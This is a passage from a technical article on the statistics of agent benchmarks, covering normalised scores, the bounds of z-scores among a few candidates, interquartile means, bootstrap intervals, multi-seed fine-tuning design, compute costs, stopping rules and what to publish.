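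$$\frac{68.5 - 96.7}{67.1 - 96.7} = 0.95$$

so agents that had lost 28 points would seem to have closed 95% of the gap. Wiedmann and colleagues define the measure only for tasks on which the specialist is better, and leave this one out.

Another task passes that test but still gives a misleading result. Agents had to estimate redshift, which indicates distance, from images of 20 galaxies. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for giving every galaxy the average redshift, and negative for worse estimates. The language model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. The agents averaged −0.109, which becomes 0.75 on the normalised scale, while giving every galaxy the average redshift would score 0.78.

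On the redshift task, the baseline is so poor that a run can close most of the gap just by avoiding absurd answers. Wiedmann and colleagues separately check whether each run clearly beats a trivial answer, and 53.8% of the completed redshift runs fail this check. Their averages also exclude unfinished runs. On an RNA-folding task, where the language model alone scores 0, finished runs closed 85% of the gap, but only 62% of runs finished. Counting the others as zero would lower the figure to 53%.

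### Three filters and a z-score of +1.34

A z-score requires only a set of candidates, not a baseline or a reference. Raoof and colleagues used it at each stage of building their data, including to compare three ways of filtering the recorded runs before SFT. One kept only runs with at least five turns, another removed runs that had timed out, and the third removed records of subagents.

| Benchmark | Five turns or more | No timeouts | No subagents | z-score of the five-turn filter | Its lead over the lowest score |
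|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 29.00 | 26.67 | 23.00 | +1.12 | 2.7 SE |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 19.10 | 18.03 | 17.31 | +1.30 | 0.8 SE |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 11.61 | 10.49 | 10.86 | +1.34 | 0.6 SE |

The z-scores, recalculated from the published results, are largest where the evidence is weakest. On Terminal-Bench, the three scores have a mean of 10.99 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the five-turn filter has a z-score of $(11.61 - 10.99)/0.47 = +1.34$. With three attempts at each of 89 tasks, the scores correspond to 31, 28 and 29 successes out of 267, and their standard errors are 1.2 to 1.35 points. With errors of that size, the highest and lowest scores of three equally good filters would differ by about 2.2 points on average, twice the observed difference.

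The z-score is large because the best of three candidates cannot get a small one. Call the three z-scores $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge z_3$. By construction they sum to 0 and their squares sum to 3. Replacing $z_3$ with $-z_1 - z_2$ in the sum of squares gives

$$z_1^2 + z_1 z_2 + z_2^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}$$

Since $z_2$ is at least $z_3$, it is at least $-z_1/2$, and it is at most $z_1$. As $z_2$ moves from the lower limit to the upper one, the left side grows from $\tfrac{3}{4}z_1^2$ to $3z_1^2$. Therefore

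$$\tfrac{3}{4}z_1^2 \le \tfrac{3}{2} \le 3z_1^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.71 \le z_1 \le 1.41$$

The best candidate gets +0.71 if it ties with the second and +1.41 if the other two tie. Only the position of the middle score matters. Dividing every difference by 1,000 would leave the +1.34 unchanged, and only a three-way tie has no z-score. (For $n$ candidates, the limits are $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ and $\sqrt{n-1}$. Some authors calculate the standard deviation with $n-1$ in place of $n$, which lowers the limits for three candidates to 0.58 and 1.15.)

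The five-turn filter may still be the best of the three. It came first on all three benchmarks, but if the filters were equally good and the benchmarks' errors were independent, there would be about a one in nine chance of some filter doing that. Raoof and colleagues also compared it with a random selection of runs containing the same number of tokens. It led by 5.4 points on SWE-bench and 3.8 on Terminal-Bench, each more than two standard errors. This comparison is much better evidence than the z-score, though it too comes from one trained model per condition.

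### When benchmarks disagree

The same researchers also compared six ways of rewriting task descriptions, such as adding constraints or making tasks harder, and described the results as "within noise". The average z-scores range from +0.39 for unchanged tasks to −0.62, compared with +1.25 to −0.90 for the filters. A reader might conclude from the narrower range that the rewriting methods differ less than the filters do.

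In raw points, the rewriting methods' SWE-bench scores range from 10.7% to 24.3%, a wider spread than the filters' 23.0% to 29.0%. Adding constraints produced the highest SWE-bench score of these methods but the lowest scores on the other two benchmarks, so its average z-score came last. An average z-score is high when a method does well on every benchmark and close to zero when its high and low scores cancel out, whatever the noise. "Within noise" fairly describes the finding that no method reliably beat the original tasks, but rewriting still had an effect, since making tasks harder lowered the SWE-bench score by 10 points, or 4.9 standard errors.

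A model's z-score also depends on which other models it is compared with. The project's main RL model has the same three benchmark scores in every comparison, but its average z-score is +1.73 among eight sources of RL tasks, +1.2 among five training recipes and +0.32 among three near-repeats of its own training run. Each average describes the model only relative to its comparison group, so these averages can't be compared across papers.

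Min-max scaling, which rescales scores by the lowest and highest candidate, has a stronger form of the same weakness. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that it may exaggerate small differences when a dataset has few entries to compare. With only two candidates, a lead of a single task gives the leader a score of 1 and the other a score of 0.

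### Where z-scores are useful

Z-scores are useful for choosing among candidates, which requires ranking them but not measuring how far apart they are. If three benchmarks are equally important, z-scores keep any one of them from deciding the choice just because its scores are more spread out. They also work when a baseline is near zero, and they don't require an agreed reference. These advantages hold best when the candidates really differ. Among the 95 task sources, Terminal-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, more than the error of a typical score. Among the three filters, the standard deviation was 0.47 points, well below the error, so the z-scores gave the most weight per point to the benchmark that distinguished the filters least.

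A ranking is more trustworthy if a different ranking method gives the same result. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, ranks its entries in two ways, one of them by average z-score, and checks whether the same models come out on top. In OpenThoughts-Agent, the top-ranked teacher, the model that produces the runs for SFT, changes with the method. GLM 4.7 came first by z-score, with +0.73 against +0.66 for Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5, but third by raw average, 0.43 points behind Kimi K2.5. The standard error of that 0.43-point difference is about 1.3 points, so neither order has much support.

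Qian and colleagues found a larger reversal. Two evaluation setups ranked six small Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first in one came last in the other. One setup rescaled scores against random guessing and the other used z-scores. The setups also differed in how they presented questions and scored answers, so the rescaling may explain only part of the reversal.

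### Interquartile means

Reinforcement learning researchers met these problems earlier, when they trained agents on video games whose scores aren't comparable. They usually set a random player's score in each game to 0 and an average human's to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that averages of such scores can depend on a few games. Two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on one Atari game. On Procgen, another set of games, papers had divided each score by that of a common baseline algorithm, and a small fraction of the games dominated the resulting average.

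"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It estimates the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each game, recalculates the interquartile mean, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In tests on Atari games, these intervals were about right with ten training runs per game and too narrow with three. The method keeps the set of games fixed, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of games.

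This remains a standard way to report results on Atari, as in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). The interquartile mean has also appeared in work on language-model agents. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on which tool results an agent should keep in its context, uses it for the number of tokens consumed, with 10,000 bootstrap samples drawn within each difficulty level. The method suits token counts because a few very long runs can distort an ordinary average.

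The interquartile mean does not suit pass/fail results on single tasks. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the results, so an agent that solves 13.5% of its tasks scores 0 because all its successes are in the top quarter. An agent that solves 1.5% also scores 0. For a success rate $p$ between 25% and 75%, the interquartile mean is $(p - 0.25)/0.5$, which doubles both the differences between agents and the error in those differences. The method makes sense for agents only when each value it pools is already an average, such as one run's score on one benchmark.

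Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small sets of tasks scored 0 or 1. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), ordinary bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. On data from real evaluations, they did so 86% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 100.

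### Carrying the error into the new units

Normalising a score by subtracting one fixed number and dividing by another rescales the gain and its standard error by the same factor. A gain of 3 points with a standard error of 3 points is still one standard error after any such normalisation. If a paper reports a normalised gain without a normalised standard error, a reader can divide the original standard error by the same number.

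Averages over several benchmarks need more care because rescaling changes the weights. If the method divides each of $m$ benchmarks by a number $d_q$, and the errors on the benchmarks are independent, the average has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_q}{d_q}\right)^2}$$

The raw average sets every $d_q$ to 1. On that average, the five-turn filter leads the subagent filter by 2.84 points with a standard error of 1.23, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors. In z-scores, the lead is 2.15 with a standard error of 1.7 if the three standard deviations are treated as fixed, so it is only 1.3 standard errors. The z-scores give a point on Terminal-Bench five times the weight of a point on SWE-bench, although the standard error is nearly as large on Terminal-Bench. They therefore magnify the noise on Terminal-Bench more than the clearer difference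 on SWE-bench.

The standard deviations are estimated from the same noisy scores, so they are uncertain too, and the baselines and references have errors of their own. A bootstrap can include all these errors if it repeats the whole calculation, including normalisation, for every resample. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses the lowest and highest scores over all the bootstrap samples as the ends of the scale. Neither procedure can recover variation that the data do not contain. Each filter here produced only one trained model, so a claim that the filter itself is better needs a wider interval, whatever the units.

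## How to design and report a multi-seed comparison

Before measuring training noise, researchers have to decide how many models to train and how many times to test each one. Suppose a small group wants to know whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its recorded agent runs makes Qwen3-8B better at fixing bugs, and plans to test the model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

### Decisions before the first test

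The group must first choose its claim. It chooses to claim that its data improves Qwen3-8B on codebases absent from that data. This is a recipe claim, so the group needs several trained models.

The next step is to choose the smallest gain worth detecting. Jarmak recommends the smallest improvement that would change a decision, such as whether to deploy a model. Writing it down in advance prevents people from redefining success after they see the results. Nobody in this group would switch models for less than 3 points, so the group has no reason to run a study large enough to detect a 1-point gain.

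Both models need the same harness, settings, and tasks, with each task in the same state. Jarmak describes a planned experiment in which one agent would have worked on the original codebases and the other on transformed copies. A task-by-task comparison would have been invalid because tasks with the same name differed between the agents.

Finally, the group needs a rule for which models to report. It will test the last checkpoint of every training run and include runs that go badly in its results.

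### Seeds, runs and tasks

The group trains $S$ models with different seeds, tests each one $R$ times, and tests the released model $B$ times. The estimated gain is the trained models' average score minus the released model's average score. If the errors are independent, its variance on this fixed set of tasks is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{S R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{B}$$

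Here $\sigma_T$ is the training noise and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation between runs of one model. The released model adds no training noise.

The table assumes ten baseline runs and uses invented values of 1.5 points for both $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_E$. Every row has ten test runs of trained models. The margins are half the width of a 95% confidence interval, in points.

| Trained models × runs of each | Standard error | Margin if the noise is known | Typical margin if estimated from these runs |
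|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 1.64 | 3.2 | no estimate possible |
| 2 × 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | about 9 |
| 5 × 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With one trained model, the first term stays at $1.5^2$ however often the group tests it, so the standard error cannot fall below 1.5 points. Testing five models twice each lowers it to 0.95 points and takes the same ten test runs as testing one model ten times.

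The last column is the realistic one, because researchers seldom know the noise in advance. Each trained model's average score already contains both kinds of noise, so the group can divide the standard deviation of those $S$ averages by $\sqrt{S}$ and combine the result with the baseline's standard error. Welch's t-test works this way and widens the margin to allow for poorly estimated standard deviations. Jarmak considers it a better default for small independent samples than the version that assumes equal variances. With two trained models, the margin is so wide that the interval is almost useless. With five, the group has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.1 points, close to its target.

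*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares two sources of training data for Qwen3-32B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One model trained on the new data scored 24.3%, and three models trained on equally large samples of an older dataset scored 19.9%, 17.2% and 17.9%. The new model leads their average by 6.0 points. If both sources have the same standard deviation, estimated at 1.4 points from the three models trained on older data, the lead is 3.7 standard errors. That would be very strong evidence if the standard deviation were known, but an estimate from three models is so imprecise that the p-value is about 0.07.

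Testing one model more often can't make up for training with too few seeds, because it doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained by the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test, while sampling new answers from a single checkpoint typically moved its score by about 0.6 points.

Repeating the comparison with more seeds or runs doesn't measure how the gain would change with other tasks. If the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$, choosing $N$ tasks at random adds $\sigma_G^2/N$ to the variance. Suppose fine-tuning helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so that $\sigma_G$ is 25 points. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the five-model design rises from 0.95 to about 1.5 points. With 100 tasks, the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of 2.5 points,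 regardless of the number of models and runs.

### What the comparison costs

Raoof and colleagues needed 160 GPU-hours to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded runs, so fine-tuning five models would take 800. The budget should allow for more than that, because their appendix lists about four hours on 24 machines for the same job. With four GPUs per machine, that would be 384 GPU-hours per model.

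Bjarnason and colleagues needed 44 GPU-hours per pass for a 32B model. At that rate, the group's 20 passes would take 880 GPU-hours, although an 8B model should need less. Including training, the total is about 1,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for one trained model and the same number of passes. The five-model design uses about 60% more GPU-hours and has a 42% smaller standard error, which the one-model design could not match however many passes it used.

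The formula also shows how to divide a budget between training and testing. If training a model costs $c_T$ and one test run costs $c_E$, the trained models cost $S(c_T + R\,c_E)$ and contribute a variance of $(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/R)/S$. The product of the two does not depend on $S$, and it is smallest when

$$R = \frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_E}}$$

If training and evaluation contribute equal noise, and training a model takes 160 GPU-hours while evaluating it once takes 44, the best $R$ is 1.9, or about two evaluation runs per model. If training took 1,100 GPU-hours, like the main RL run in OpenThoughts-Agent, the best $R$ would be five.

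Smaller test sets reduce the time needed for repeated runs. For their pipeline experiments, Raoof and colleagues tested each model three times on three benchmarks with 289 tasks in total, which makes 867 attempts per model. They ran 32 attempts at a time by default. If an attempt took 20 minutes on average, testing one model would take about nine hours.

### When five trained models are too many

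Many small groups lack the compute to train every model five times, so requiring five runs would favour large companies. This objection is serious for RL, where five runs like OpenThoughts-Agent's would take 5,500 GPU-hours. It is weaker for SFT, where groups often use their budget to try many recipes once. Raoof and colleagues trained one model on each of 95 task sources, using about 15,200 GPU-hours at 160 each. Single runs were enough to discard the worst sources, which scored far below the best. Training four more models on each of the best five sources would have added 3,200 GPU-hours, or 21%, and shown how much the ranking of those five depended on luck.

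One trained model and a task-by-task comparison can be enough to support the narrower claim that a checkpoint is better than its starting point on a particular set of tasks. On the 100 SWE-bench tasks, OpenThoughts-Agent's main RL run turned 18 failures into successes and one success into a failure. If RL had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

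Some effects are also much more stable than accuracy. The three models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained to reason in Greek varied widely in accuracy, but all three reasoned entirely in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A single run would have shown that the training changed the language. *What Broke & Why* accepts one seed when measurements from a single trial can show that seed variation must be small. Repeated tests of one checkpoint can't show that seed variation is small for accuracy, as the 31.1% in *Projected Distillation* shows.

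Pilot runs can help a group choose the number of test runs. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the variance, which would leave the standard deviation uncertain by about a sixth. Few groups can train 20 pilot models, and a smaller training pilot estimates the standard deviation poorly. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, and the two ends of the interval for the standard deviation from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs imply seed counts that differ by a factor of about 145. A planner would do better to take a cautious value from several similar studies.

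### Benchmarks that small models can partly solve

A group can also get more information from each attempt by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. OpenThoughts-TBLite has 100 command-line tasks in four difficulty bands, and its developers intended it as a fast substitute for Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Raoof and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B, its TBLite score rose from 1.3% to 7.8%, a gain of 5.7 standard errors. Its score on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, a gain of half a standard error.

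However, results on the two benchmarks sometimes differ. RL after SFT raised the score from 6.7% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of 3.7 standard errors, but only from 14.8% to 16.0% on TBLite. A group that looked at both and reported the better one would be selecting for luck, so it should name its main benchmark in advance. TBLite also still requires a suitable harness, since the released Qwen3-8B scores 1.3% on it in Terminus-2 and 5.9% in its best harness.

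The newest benchmarks may suit small models less well. Terminal-Bench 4.0 drops tasks that strong models nearly always solve, and these may be the tasks that a small model could solve. Its method of setting time, processor and memory limits is still worth copying. The developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

Other methods run only part of a benchmark. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on this subject and found benchmarks on which fewer than 20% of the test items gave nearly the same results as the full set. They warn that models with similar scores may need almost all of it. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops individual runs early, once a predictor trained on other agents' runs can predict the outcome with high confidence. It reproduced a ranking of 16 agents, except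 that three neighbouring agents moved by one place. But a released model and its fine-tuned version may well be neighbours in a ranking, and swapping them would reverse the result. Fine-tuning could also change the behaviour that the predictor relies on.

### Stopping rules

Checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as the gain is significant produces extra false positives, just as testing on more benchmarks does. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a recipe with no effect appears significant at least once about 14% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary intervals can fail in this way when the data determine the stopping time.

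The simplest solution is to fix the number of seeds and runs in advance. To be able to stop early, the group can plan five checks and require a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each one instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% when the noise is known. More flexible methods, such as the one in *CELEUS*, give intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

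Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this on nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten attempts each. Stopping when a 97% interval for the score was less than 5 points wide cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. For scores below 1%, the rule requires an interval one-fifth as wide, so that it doesn't miss rare successes. No score in the nine evaluations was low enough to trigger this stricter limit, although small agents often score that low.

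A 5-point interval is also too wide for a 3-point gain. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about six times as many attempts, so the savings would be smaller. The rule only determines when to stop testing a model, so the group still has to set the number of training seeds.

### What to publish

Reporting standards for agents have begun to appear. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and suitable baselines. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes publishing a "Harness Card" with every score, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends reporting results for the model and harness as a pair. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, does not cover agents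 and refers readers to other guidance, including a NIST draft on benchmark evaluations. These documents are mainly about testing models, so a fine-tuning study also has to report its training seeds.

According to *FlyAOC* (2026), even several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, introduced their results without confidence intervals. *FlyAOC*, which tests agents on cataloguing fruit-fly genes, reports intervals but states that they cover variation from the choice of genes, not from repeated runs.

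Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) also report training noise separately in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They tested whether mathematics training data helps more when it shares the test problems' topic or their method of solution. They fine-tuned five small models with three seeds for each set of training data. Data with the same method gave better results for every model, with an average advantage of 10.8 points in one collection of problems and 14.3 points in another.

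The paper's 95% intervals come from resampling the test problems and, as it states, leave out training noise. A separate table gives the result for each seed. For Gemma 3 4B in the second collection, the advantage was 13.0 points, with an interval from 11.2 to 14.8. The three seeds gave 15.1, 10.6 and 13.1. Two of these can lie outside the interval because it describes the average of the three seeds on other problems of the same kind. With both the interval and the per-seed results, a reader can combine the standard error from the problems (0.9 points) with that from the seeds (1.3 points), for a total of about 1.6 points. The advantage is still about eight times as large.

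Goudarzi and colleagues also published a failed run. When they repeated the experiment by training all the weights instead of a small adapter, training did not converge for one of the five models. They left that model out of the average advantage of 11.1 points but reported its advantage of 0.5 points. Including it lowers the average to 9.0 points.

For the bug-fixing study, a complete report would contain the following:

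| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The outcome of every attempt, labelled by task, run and training seed | Compare the models task by task and separate the sources of noise |
| The score of every trained model, including failed runs | Estimate training noise and check for selection |
| Intervals that state which noise they cover | Judge whether the result applies to other seeds or other tasks |
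| Raw scores beside any normalised ones | Recalculate the result with another baseline or reference |
| The harness version, prompt, tools, decoding settings, context length, time limits and retries | Repeat the test and look for settings that favour one model |
| The original plan, with the smallest gain of interest, the selection and stopping rules, and all benchmarks tried | Distinguish planned results from those chosen afterwards |

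Reporting the harness settings doesn't have to take much space. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, has a table of the settings that differ from each harness's defaults, such as a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B in Terminus-2.

With invented results, the group could describe a clear gain in one sentence:

> We trained five models with our recipe and ran each final checkpoint twice on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They solved an average of 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 13.2% for the released Qwen3-8B over ten runs in the same harness. The gain is 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 11.1. This interval covers variation from training seeds and repeated runs, but not from the choice of tasks.

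If the trained models had averaged 14.6% instead, the sentence would need a different conclusion:

> The average gain was 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.7 that accounts for the same sources of noise. We therefore cannot tell whether the recipe helps. A gain of 3 points, the smallest that would matter to us, is still possible.
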